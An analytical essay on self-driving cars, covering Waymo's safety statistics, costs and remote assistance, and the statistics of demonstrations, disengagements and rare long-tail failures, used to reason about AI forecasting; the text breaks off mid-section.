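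Waymo's cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The number of crashes is fairly small, but if we treat them as random events, the true reduction is still likely between about 60% and 76%.

The results varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco figure. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. A human driver would have about two reportable crashes in that distance, so one crash more or less would change the Austin result a lot.

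The method has two weaknesses, which bias the comparison in opposite directions. IIHS estimates, according to CBT News, that half of all property-damage crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, so the true human rate is higher than 4.06 and the comparison may be unfair to Waymo. But the operators write the descriptions of their own crashes, and they leave things out. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar reasonable-person test to operators' reports. Among crashes where the report named a police agency, the model classified nearly half as not worth reporting, almost always because the written description never mentioned the police. If the IIHS researchers missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes for the same reason, the real number would be 128, and Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower than the human one.

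Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but part of that reduction is because many of its cars were empty when they crashed, with nobody inside to hurt. Jang found no passenger in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more serious ones, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes when the car had a passenger and in 14% when it did not. For human drivers the figure was 66%. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. Applying the occupied-car rate to the whole fleet would shrink the 81% reduction to about 70%, which is still large. This estimate is rough because trips with passengers may use different roads at different times of day.

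Waymo's own researchers have also published peer-reviewed comparisons. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving across eleven types of crash in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to Jang, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo (2026) claims 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles. The independent study is more useful to anyone who distrusts a company's account of itself, although it also relies on Waymo for the mileage.

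Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't involve the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance. These reductions are larger than IIHS's, probably because liability claims depend on who was at fault, and other people cause most of the crashes that driverless cars are in. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit someone else about once for every eight times someone hit them, compared with a ratio of one to one for human-driven cars.

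It is still unclear how often driverless cars kill people. Road crashes in the United States cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026 and by October was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At the US rate, human drivers would be involved in about four deaths over the distance Waymo had covered by October, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

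The IIHS comparison also excludes freeways, because Waymo did not carry passengers on them during those years, and it does not cover Tesla. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) explains that operators have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. There is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on city streets, but the evidence for other companies and for freeways is thin.

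### Coverage

Waymo's service areas in Herger's table add up to nearly 1,600 square miles, and Lambert reported about 250 more in late October, for a total of about 1,850. Tesla's eight driverless areas cover roughly 1,600 square miles, including 690 in Austin. The two companies overlap in several cities, so adding their totals would count some areas twice. The United States has roughly 100,000 square miles of urban land, and Waymo covers less than 2% of it.

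Waymo's service covers a larger share of the people than of the land, since the company chose dense and busy places. But in Houston, where it served 50 square miles in September, residents could use it only for trips that began and ended inside that area. California has approved a much bigger territory. Hubbard counts 6,298 census tracts in Waymo's latest filing, up from 1,796, but he calls this a statement of intent because the public data don't show which tracts have had rides.

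Freeways have been the least dependable part of the service. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 over construction zones, and resumed them in late July. On 11 November California banned its driverless cars from every freeway in the state for the same reason, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its other markets. Its cars still run on ordinary streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Bad weather can also interrupt the service. According to FutureSearch, storms in the Bay Area stopped it for about two days in late November.

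### Cost and empty miles

Nobody outside Waymo knows what a ride costs to provide, because Alphabet reports Waymo's results together with those of several other businesses, in a division called Other Bets. Hong reports that this division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. If the whole loss were Waymo's, it would be about $300 a ride. The true figure must be lower, because the other businesses account for part of the loss, and a growing company also spends heavily on research and on cities that haven't opened yet. The division's revenue is also a poor guide, since it rose only 8% in a year when Waymo's Californian rides rose 53%.

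Investors seem willing to wait for Waymo to make a profit. They put $16 billion into the company in February at a valuation of $126 billion, and in October it borrowed $5 billion, its first debt. But a high price doesn't require much confidence, as Christiano observed of the valuations in 2016.

The California filings show that miles driven without a rider are an important source of cost. In the third quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles there had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Between the two quarters, the cars drove 18% more miles but gave 3% fewer rides. The average ride was 4.25 miles, but the fleet drove about 8.2 miles for each one. Hubbard offers several possible explanations, including a fleet that grew faster than demand, cars preparing for new territory, and disruption from the freeway pause. He says the data can't distinguish between them.

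Taxis with human drivers also travel empty between fares. California's air regulator estimated that ride-hailing cars ran about 39% of their miles without a passenger in 2018, so Waymo's share of empty miles was close to normal in the second quarter and noticeably worse in the third. Empty miles reduce Waymo's safety advantage over private cars, which always carry at least a driver. If about half of Waymo's miles carry nobody, its 1.28 crashes per million miles become roughly 2.5 per million miles with a passenger, which is about 40% below the human rate instead of the headline 68%.

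### Remote assistance

In the third quarter, Waymo's cars in California stopped for help from remote staff 161,824 times, or once every 206 miles. That is about four stops for every hundred rides, although some of the stops happened while the car was empty.

This number measures something different from Uber's goal of one intervention every 13 miles, from its Arizona tests in early 2018. Uber's safety drivers took the wheel to prevent a mistake, whereas Waymo's software usually detects that it is stuck and requests help while the car is standing still. Such a stop is mostly a nuisance and an expense, but it would be dangerous in the wrong place or if the software failed to detect that it needed help.

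The rate was the same in the second quarter. This is only two quarters of data, and Waymo was moving into new areas, which may have hidden some improvement. Still, collisions per million miles fell to 6.0 over the same period, the lowest in the seven quarters that California has published in this form. That count includes any contact, however slight, so it is much higher than the IIHS figure. The cars appear to be getting better at avoiding crashes without needing any less help.

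A taxi company may find the present rate of requests for human advice tolerable, since one employee can presumably look after many cars. The same rate would be much less tolerable in a private car. If the rate on city streets applied to all driving, an American who drives 13,000 miles a year would have to wait for a stranger's advice about 64 times, or more than once a week.

### Is driving solved?

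Yarrow Bouchard argued in late 2025 that self-driving was neither solved nor close to being solved. Bouchard relied heavily on Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025, Karpathy had said the job was nowhere near finished. He said that Waymo had very few cars, that they were uneconomical, and that remote staff were more involved than people thought, but he admitted that he knew nothing specific about Waymo's system.

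Bouchard also argued that most of the companies that tried had failed or given up. Waymo had signed agreements in 2018 for up to 82,000 vehicles but was running about 2,000 seven years later, although nothing prevented it from buying more. Alphabet had brought in outside investors, which seemed odd to Bouchard if Waymo was about to become enormously profitable. The cars depended on detailed maps and remote staff, and Bouchard suspected that engineers also adjusted the software street by street, which would be impractical for a whole country. Tesla had more driving data than anyone and had still failed to produce a system that worked everywhere.

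The argument about Tesla has held up worst. Bouchard expected nothing to come of the Austin pilot, but within weeks Tesla had started removing the safety monitors, and it now runs driverless cars in eight cities. We can't tell how safe they are without Tesla's mileage and a full account of its crashes, and Tesla may simply be accepting a risk that Waymo would not. But the claim that its approach "didn't work" needs at least some revision.

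The suspicion that Waymo has to adapt its software street by street also looks weaker than it did. Waymo opened in four cities on one day in February 2026 and in three more on 1 September. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said the company can sometimes go from mapping a city to paid rides in a few months. She has an interest in making expansion sound easy, but the opening dates are public, and a company that had to adapt its software to each street could hardly have opened in so many cities so quickly. The fleet has more than doubled since Bouchard wrote, though it is still about a twentieth of 82,000.

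Bouchard's claims about money and remote help are better supported. Losses at Waymo's division have grown, and the cars still stop for help every couple of hundred miles. The freeway ban came a year after the essay and fits its argument well. We would not consider a human driver fully competent if they could not be trusted near roadworks on a freeway, even if they had a superb record in town.

Part of the dispute is about what "solved" means. Karpathy said he meant self-driving on such a scale that people no longer need a driving licence. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's other chief executive, prefers to ask whether a car needs a human driver behind the wheel, and treats the rest as nuance. The problem is solved by Dolgov's test wherever Waymo operates, but it is clearly unsolved by Karpathy's, regardless of the number of rides in fifteen cities.

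But Bouchard also predicted that Waymo might lose money forever or shut down as Cruise did, and that prediction doesn't depend on definitions. A company with half a million rides a week and new loans isn't about to close. It could still lose money for many years, and the public accounts don't yet show whether each new ride reduces the loss or adds to it.

### How the finish line changes the delay

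The length of the delay depends almost entirely on what one was waiting for. If the due date was the end of 2020, roughly what people expected in the mid-2010s, the results are:

| Finish line | Reached | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One ride on public roads with nobody driving | October 2015 | Five years early |
| A driverless taxi service open to the public somewhere in America | October 2020 | None |
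| A service open to everyone, at all hours, in a dense big city | June 2024 | Three and a half years |
| Service in ten cities | February 2026, or October 2026 if anyone must be able to ride | Five to six years |
| No need for a driving licence | Not yet | Six years so far |

For the 2015 ride, Google sent Steve Mahan, who is blind, through Austin alone in a prototype with no steering wheel. The public could not buy a similar ride until five years later. The first and fourth rows are more than ten years apart, so two people who agree on every fact can still disagree by a decade about when driverless cars "arrived".

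How long the last row will take is mostly guesswork. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion, roughly 16,500 times as much, so Waymo would have to double its mileage thirteen times to account for half of American driving. Its Californian mileage nearly doubled in the past year. If the whole company kept up that pace, it would reach half around 2039. If each doubling took two years, the date would be about 2052, which falls within the 30 to 50 years that Urmson gave in 2019. Other companies would bring these dates forward, and freeway bans or a shortage of money would push them back.

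Some people could do without a licence much sooner. Someone who lives and works in central San Francisco arguably can already, though many city dwellers could before driverless cars existed. Tesla has begun inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab, which owners cannot drive themselves, for private use. Kothari notes that it is still unclear how the car will meet federal safety standards.

For an argument about AGI, the choice of row matters more than the exact number of years. The first AGI is probably most like the taxi service of October 2020 or the one of June 2024, when the software could clearly do the job in at least one demanding place. AI replacing most workers is closer to the last two rows.

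## Why did good demonstrations say so little about readiness?

In about 2014, three years before he joined Tesla, Andrej Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's self-driving cars. It drove perfectly, and he thought the product was very close. He recalled the ride in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, a podcast interview from October 2025, and said he is now "extremely unimpressed" by demonstrations of any kind. Such cars didn't become available to everyone in San Francisco until June 2024, about ten years after his ride.

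Karpathy probably saw nothing that should have warned him, because even a car that is years from being ready will usually give a perfect ride.

### What a clean ride rules out

Suppose a car makes serious mistakes at a constant average rate of *r* per mile, and that a mistake in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through one mile cleanly is about 1 − *r*. For *n* miles it is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times, which for small *r* is very close to

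exp(−*rn*)

Karpathy did not say how long his ride was, but twenty miles is a reasonable guess. The formula then gives these results:

| Average distance between failures | Chance of a clean 20-mile ride |
|---|---|
| 5 miles | 2% |
| 20 miles | 37% |
| 100 miles | 82% |
| 1,000 miles | 98% |
| 10,000 miles | 99.8% |

A clean ride is good evidence against the car in the top row, but it does little to distinguish the others. A passenger who thought beforehand that the 100-mile car and the 10,000-mile car were equally likely should afterwards favour the 10,000-mile car by odds of only 1.2 to 1, even though it is a hundred times more reliable.

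The same formula shows how high the failure rate could still be after a clean run. Setting exp(−*rn*) equal to 5% gives *rn* = ln 20, or about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean run of *n* miles would happen less than one time in twenty, so *n* clean miles rule out only rates above about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For twenty miles, that is 0.15 failures per mile, so Karpathy's perfect ride was compatible with a car that failed about once every seven miles.

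*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, puts the rate for human drivers in America at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. That is nearly 80,000 times the seven miles between failures that the ride could establish. The gap is almost five nines (tenfold cuts in the failure rate), and the ride gave Karpathy very little idea of where in that gap the car was.

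Even this overstates what a demonstration shows, because real failure rates vary with the street, the weather and the time of day. A ride without failures on dry suburban roads is mainly evidence of how the car performs in those conditions.

We license human drivers after a single short drive. RAND discussed this comparison in testimony and pointed out that a road test could show that an autonomous vehicle has basic driving skills, but could not assess its safety. The test works tolerably well for people because the examiner already knows a lot about them. A learner who can park and merge will almost certainly also recognise a fallen ladder and want to avoid it, and we have long experience of how people drive after they pass. In 2014 nobody had comparable experience of driving software, so a good short drive was much weaker evidence of how it would handle situations the drive hadn't included.

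### Demonstrations that someone chose

The arithmetic so far assumes that the passenger saw the only ride, or one picked at random. Many famous demonstrations were neither.

Karpathy traces the history of self-driving back to a truck that drove itself at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. In 1995 two of the university's researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan whose computer steered for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles. They worked the accelerator and brake themselves, and said so openly. The percentage makes the system sound closer to a finished product than it was, because it covered only steering, mostly on long-distance highways. Even then, they had to steer by hand for about fifty miles. A driverless taxi service opened to the public 25 years later.

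Tesla's video of October 2016 was more misleading. It shows a car driving through suburban streets to Tesla's offices and parking itself, after a caption stating that the person in the driver's seat is there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, who ran Tesla's Autopilot software, testified in 2022 that the car followed a route Tesla had mapped in advance. Drivers had taken over during practice runs, and one car had hit a fence while trying to park.

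Tesla had to report its Californian tests to the state, which gives us a rough idea of how those cars were performing. For 2016 it reported 550 miles of autonomous driving and 182 disengagements, or about one every three miles. If disengagements came at random, about one ten-mile drive in 27 would have none, and a film crew can easily make 27 attempts. More generally, if a single attempt has a chance *p* of going well, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which gets close to 1 with enough attempts, even for a poor car. A viewer who doesn't know *k* can therefore learn very little from seeing one successful drive.

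Karpathy thinks a demonstration prepared for you is worse evidence than one you can interact with. A good reason to agree with him is that the maker of a prepared demonstration can choose its best attempt to show you. If a stranger names the destination, the maker loses most of that control, although the stranger still sees only twenty miles of driving.

### How far is far enough?

A company that wants to prove its cars safe can drive further. Kalra and Paddock worked out how much further, taking deaths as the hardest case. Their first calculation uses the same reasoning as the one above. If *R* is the chance of getting through a mile without a failure, *n* clean miles demonstrate that reliability with confidence *C* = 1 − *R*^*n*, so the distance required is

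*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln *R*

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Google had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

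The 275 million miles are a minimum, because cars that are merely as good as people will probably kill somebody over that distance. For cars that do have fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock use a second formula:

*n* = *λ*₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*λ*₀ − *λ*₁)]²

Here *λ*₀ is the human rate and *λ*₁ is the car's. The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The required distance depends on the inverse square of the difference between the two rates, so it grows quickly as the car's rate approaches the human rate. Demonstrating a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles, and a 5% improvement takes 215 billion, which the hundred cars would need nearly 10,000 years to drive.

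More common events need much less driving:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever methods they used. They suggested simulation, focused tests and pilot projects to supplement test driving, which was a good forecast of how Waymo proceeded. Waymo did eventually drive the 275 million miles, but as a taxi service, after deciding that the cars were safe enough to release.

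Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to its safety data page. At about 50 million miles a quarter, it passed 275 million in early July, ten years after the RAND study.

This does not mean Waymo has passed RAND's test, which allows no deaths. It also isn't obvious which deaths should count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane and died. A fair comparison would have to include this death, even if it would seem harsh to blame the Waymo. The human rate of 1.09 includes every road death, regardless of fault. One death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 580 million.

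Waymo points out that a national crash rate divides each crash among the miles of all the vehicles involved, whereas a company's record counts the whole crash against its own car. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which works out to 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. For the same reason, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is a somewhat unfairly strict standard for a fleet. Waymo's software has also changed since its first million miles. The company combines all its releases because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse, but a sceptic could reasonably reply that each major release is a different driver.

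Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. It does claim one for serious injuries and deaths combined, with about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If its rate of deaths alone were 80% below the human rate, it could probably show this in far fewer than 11 billion miles, because RAND's estimates in the billions are for cars only slightly safer than human drivers. After 580 million miles, Waymo would have roughly an 87% chance of having had no more than two deaths, which would be few enough for a statistically significant result. At 50 million miles a quarter, it would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

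Simulation offers a quicker but less direct answer. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence, but it comes from Waymo itself and tests the software only on the kinds of crashes that human drivers have.

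### The march of nines

Forecasters in 2016 didn't need proof of safety to ask how fast the cars were improving and when they would be good enough. Karpathy describes this progress as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine and makes a good demonstration. Each additional nine, first to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. He told Patel that the team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, though he wasn't sure of the number, and that there were still more to go.

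If a team gains *k* nines a year, and its failure rate today is *f*₀, then its failure rate after *t* years is

*f*(*t*) = *f*₀ × 10^(−*kt*)

This is exponential improvement. The wait for a product is

years = nines still needed / nines per year

Two or three nines in five years is 0.4 to 0.6 a year. A team that still needed five nines would therefore have to wait between eight and twelve and a half years:

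| Nines still needed | At 0.4 a year | At 0.6 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 3 | 7.5 years | 5 years |
| 5 | 12.5 years | 8.3 years |

So a product can improve rapidly and still arrive late. At half a nine a year, failures fall by 68% every year. After five years 99.7% of them are gone, and on a chart with a linear scale the job would look finished. But a team that started five nines short would be only halfway there. Anyone who judged readiness by the share of failures eliminated was bound to expect the cars too soon.

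The formula gives plausible dates for Karpathy's own ride from two very different starting points, so its fit with the history is only weak evidence for it. Five nines from 2014 gives a date between 2022 and 2027. But five was the gap for the worst car consistent with the ride, and Google's cars were already much better than that. In its first report to California, covering the period up to November 2015, Google gave an average of 1,244 miles between disengagements. Reaching 526,000 miles from there takes 2.6 nines, or four and a half to six and a half years, which gives a date between 2020 and 2022. Both estimates fit reasonably well, since Waymo opened its Chandler service in 2020 and its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024.

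Its main weakness as a forecasting tool is that outsiders seldom know either number. Karpathy was unsure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three, and that alone changes the wait by half. Equal work also need not mean equal time. A company that doubles its staff or its data may speed up, while the later nines may take more work than the earlier ones because the remaining failures are rarer and more varied. For general AI systems, the research group METR has measured a rate of improvement directly, which removes one of the unknowns, but a forecaster still has to decide how reliable the systems need to be.

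### California's disengagement reports

California came closest to publishing the missing numbers for cars. From 2015 it required companies that tested with safety drivers to report their autonomous miles and disengagements each year, so anyone could calculate how often disengagements occurred. The table shows the results for Google, whose project became Waymo at the end of 2016. The last column extrapolates from the first two reports, assuming that the yearly rate of improvement between them continued.

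| Report for | Miles per disengagement | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,244 | |
| 2016 | 5,128 | |
| 2017 | 5,596 | 21,000 |
| 2018 | 11,154 | 87,000 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 359,000 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 1.5 million |
| 2021 | 7,965 | 6.1 million |

The distance between disengagements grew 4.1-fold, or about 0.6 nines, in the year between the first two reports. Someone who extrapolated that growth rate in early 2017 would have predicted that by early 2020 the cars would go 526,000 miles between disengagements, the same as the distance between reported human crashes. That date is very close to the ones executives were announcing, which suggests that an honest forecaster could have reached similar dates this way.

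The actual distance barely rose in 2017. From 2016 to 2020 it grew by about 0.2 nines a year, a third of the earlier rate, and by 2020 the projection was almost fifty times the actual distance. In 2021 the actual distance fell by nearly three quarters.

A forecaster in 2017 had only two points, which are a poor basis for any projection. The first report also covered about fourteen months, not twelve, so the early rate was slightly lower than it looks. The early improvement may still have been real. A young system usually has some common faults that engineers can fix quickly, and improvement slows once they have fixed them.

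A forecaster who waited for test cars to average 526,000 miles between disengagements would have made the opposite mistake and expected driverless service too late. When Waymo opened its Chandler service in 2020, its Californian test cars were still averaging about 30,000 miles. The cars could operate without a driver at that level partly because most disengagements don't prevent a crash. Google reran its early disengagements in simulation and found that the car would have hit something in only 13 of the 341 in its first report. Kalra and Paddock describe this kind of analysis as a normal part of testing, but the average distance between disengagements doesn't reflect it.

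The count also depends heavily on things other than the software. California asked for disengagements caused by a failure of the technology or needed for safety, which left companies some discretion over what to report. A nervous safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one. A company can also raise its average by driving on easy roads, or lower it by moving to hard ones. Waymo's average lost most of four years' gains in 2021, but much of that drop probably came from heavy testing of a newer system in San Francisco rather than from a decline in its technology.

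Disengagement rates are also unreliable for comparing companies. For 2021, Cruise reported 41,719 miles per disengagement, more than five times Waymo's figure, but Cruise lost its driverless permits two years later.

The disengagement reports were better evidence than a ride around Palo Alto because they covered hundreds of thousands of miles that nobody had selected for a film. They could show that a company was far from ready. Tesla's cars averaged three miles between disengagements in 2016, which should have convinced anyone who had seen its video that they were far from ready. Once companies averaged many thousands of miles, the differences between their figures depended too much on roads, drivers and reporting for anyone to predict from them when a company would be ready.

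### Average scores and rare failures

People outside the car industry mostly followed progress through the published scores of deep learning systems on standard tests, which rose quickly throughout the 2010s. In *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), Alyssa Vance argued that these scores misled people about driving because a benchmark measures average performance, whereas a car has to match the worst-case performance of human drivers.

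One of Vance's examples is MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits. The best programs get about 99.9% of it right, and there is little point in measuring anything better, because the test has only 10,000 images and a handful of those are ambiguous. By the same formula as for clean rides, even a perfect score would rule out only error rates above about 3 in 10,000.

If a human driver makes 100 decisions per mile, one death per 100 million miles means that about one decision in ten billion is fatal. The most reliable deep learning result Vance cites, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, was a text generator that succeeded about 99.997% of the time, failing about three times in 100,000. The human failure rate is lower by a factor of roughly 300,000, or more than five nines.

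This estimate is rough, as Vance says, and it probably overstates how reliable people are. Most bad decisions on the road kill nobody, because another driver brakes or a seat belt holds. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, there are about 174 reported crashes for every death. If we count crashes instead of deaths, the human failure rate rises from one decision in ten billion to about one in 50 million, and the factor of 300,000 falls to about 1,600. Counting crashes still leaves out the many mistakes that never lead to one. Comparing a sentence from a text generator with a decision at the wheel is also awkward, because the number of nines depends on how finely one divides the task.

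One death per 100 million miles is an average, so "worst-case" isn't quite the right word for it. The more important difference is that a benchmark usually gives every mistake the same weight, while on the road a very small number of mistakes do nearly all the harm. A program can greatly improve its benchmark score by fixing common, harmless errors without fixing the dangerous ones.

With those corrections, Vance's main point holds up well. The benchmarks of 2016 couldn't show whether a car was ready, because the tests were too small to detect the rare failures that mattered. Learned systems could still reach human reliability. Vance expected that they would, with each additional nine requiring another round of engineering, and Waymo's record on serious injuries suggests that at least one system now has.

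People can make a similar mistake by judging a whole car by its progress on one task. Waymo's engineers cut pedestrian-detection errors a hundredfold, a gain of two nines on that task. If missed pedestrians had been causing a fifth of the car's serious failures, removing 99% of them would cut the total by just under 20%, a gain of about a tenth of a nine. The car would still need almost as many more nines as before.

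## Why do rare situations slow the last stage so much?

Once engineers have fixed a car's common faults, the rarer ones take more driving to find. This could slow progress a little or nearly stop it, depending on how many kinds of rare fault there are.

### The long tail in numbers

Suppose a hypothetical car fails in three groups of situations. The first group has ten kinds of situation, each causing a failure once every 10,000 miles. The second has a thousand kinds, each causing a failure once every 10 million miles, and the third has a million kinds, each causing a failure once every 10 billion miles. The first group causes 1,000 failures per million miles, and the other two cause 100 each. The third group is the long tail. Most drivers would never meet any particular kind of situation in it, and at first it causes only a twelfth of the car's failures.

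Suppose engineers permanently fix each kind of failure the first time it happens. A kind that occurs at a rate of *r* per mile has a chance of exp(−*rm*) of not having turned up after *m* miles. Adding up *r* × exp(−*rm*) over all the kinds gives the failure rate that remains:

| Miles driven | Failures per million miles | Share from the long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 199 | 50% |
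| 1 million | 190 | 52% |
| 10 million | 137 | 73% |
| 100 million | 99 | Nearly all |
| 1 billion | 90 | All |

The first 100,000 miles of driving remove 83% of the failures. Driving ten thousand times as far removes only a little over half of the rest. Improvement in Google's Californian test cars slowed in a similar way after 2016, though changes in where and how they drove may explain some of the slowdown.

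Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, gives a starker example in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). He compares two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first faces 100 kinds of surprise, each turning up once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, it meets each kind about ten times, and with luck its engineers fix them all. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each turning up once every 100 billion miles. In the same distance, it meets about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

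The two cars have the same failure rate when testing begins, so a company can't tell from that rate which one it has. It would have to check whether its car's surprises repeat. After 100 million miles, each car would have had about 100 surprises. If nobody had fixed anything, about 37 of the first car's surprises would repeat earlier ones, while nearly all of the second car's would be new. A company can look for repeats in its own logs, but outsiders usually see only totals.

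In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman wrote only that a heavy tail "could" defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. He did not claim to know which car is more realistic. Waymo has not obviously reached such a ceiling. By Hubbard's figures, its collisions in California fell from about 10.3 per million miles in the second quarter of 2026 to 6.0 in the third. But most of these collisions are probably minor bumps, and a company could reduce those for years without much progress on the rarest dangers.

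### One useful example in a million

Koopman's example assumes that engineers can fix a fault once they have seen it, but this is also difficult with a neural network. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that a network has trouble learning from rare events even when they are in its data, because examples of ordinary driving far outnumber them.

A network learns in small steps. After each batch of examples, the training software calculates how to adjust the network's numbers to reduce its errors, averaged over the batch. Liu and Feng consider a case where only the dangerous examples contain useful information about safety, and the ordinary ones add only random noise. If a fraction *ρ* of the examples are dangerous, the variance of the adjustment is at least 1/*ρ* times what it would be if the software ignored the ordinary ones. With one dangerous example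 in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large, and the software needs at least a million times as many examples to average it out.

Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential because they measure rarity in powers of ten, but the variance is inversely proportional to the probability of the event. They add that the problem gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from. In the example above, the car fails every 830 miles at first and every 10,000 miles after the first 100 million miles, so finding each failure takes twelve times as much driving.

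One remedy is to throw away the ordinary examples, which requires first identifying the useful ones. Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explains that the network needs near misses as well as crashes, because it has to learn which actions prevented a crash.

Liu and Feng also argue that rarity itself is the problem and that the shape of the distribution isn't essential. Rarity can't be the full explanation, though, because Koopman's two cars have equally rare surprises overall and differ only in how many kinds they face. A more serious weakness is the assumption that ordinary examples are as noisy as dangerous ones, which Liu and Feng say holds best at the beginning of training. A network that has mastered ordinary driving should make few errors on it, so we might expect most of the noise to disappear.

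### Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give a reason the noise might last. Both work at Mobileye, which makes driver assistance and self-driving systems. They observe that many ordinary situations have more than one right answer. A driver behind a slow lorry can overtake or wait, but a recording shows only one choice. Even if a network correctly treats the two as equally likely, training on that recording pushes it towards the choice shown.

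In the model, nine in ten examples are of one common kind, which has two equally likely right answers. The rest are spread across a great many rare cases, each with a single right answer. A small network learns from one example at a time, each described by *d* numbers.

Take a rare case that makes up a fraction *p* of the examples. After *T* examples it has appeared about *pT* times, and each appearance has pushed the network in the same direction. The signal is therefore

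signal ≈ *pT*

Meanwhile the common examples push the network at random. Random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only as the square root of their number. They also point in all sorts of directions in a space of *d* dimensions, and on average only about 1/√*d* of each push falls along the direction that matters for this rare case. That gives

noise ≈ √(*T*/*d*)

The ratio of signal to noise is *p*√(*Td*). The network can learn the case reliably once this ratio reaches about 1, which requires

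*T* ≈ 1/(*dp*²)

If *d* is 1,000 and the case makes up one example in a million, the network needs a billion examples, and the case appears among them about 1,000 times. A case ten times rarer needs 100 billion examples and must appear about 10,000 times. The total grows so quickly because a rarer case appears less often and must also appear more times.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the rare cases follow a Zipf distribution, a pattern best known from word counts, to get from single cases to an overall error rate. The *i*-th most common case has a probability proportional to 1/*i*^*β*, so a lower *β* means a heavier tail. If the network has learnt every case down to rank *i* and fails on all the rest, its error *ε* is the total probability of the remaining cases, which is proportional to 1/*i*^(*β* − 1) when *β* is above 1.

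With *β* = 2, the network has to go twice as far down the list to halve its error. The case it reaches there is four times rarer and needs 4² = 16 times as much data. With *β* = 1.25, it has to go 16 times as far, to a case 32 times rarer, which needs 32² = 1,024 times as much data. In general,

*T* ≈ 1/(*d* × *ε*^(2*β*/(*β* − 1)))

The second column below is for an imaginary learner that masters each case the first time it appears. The other two columns use the formula.

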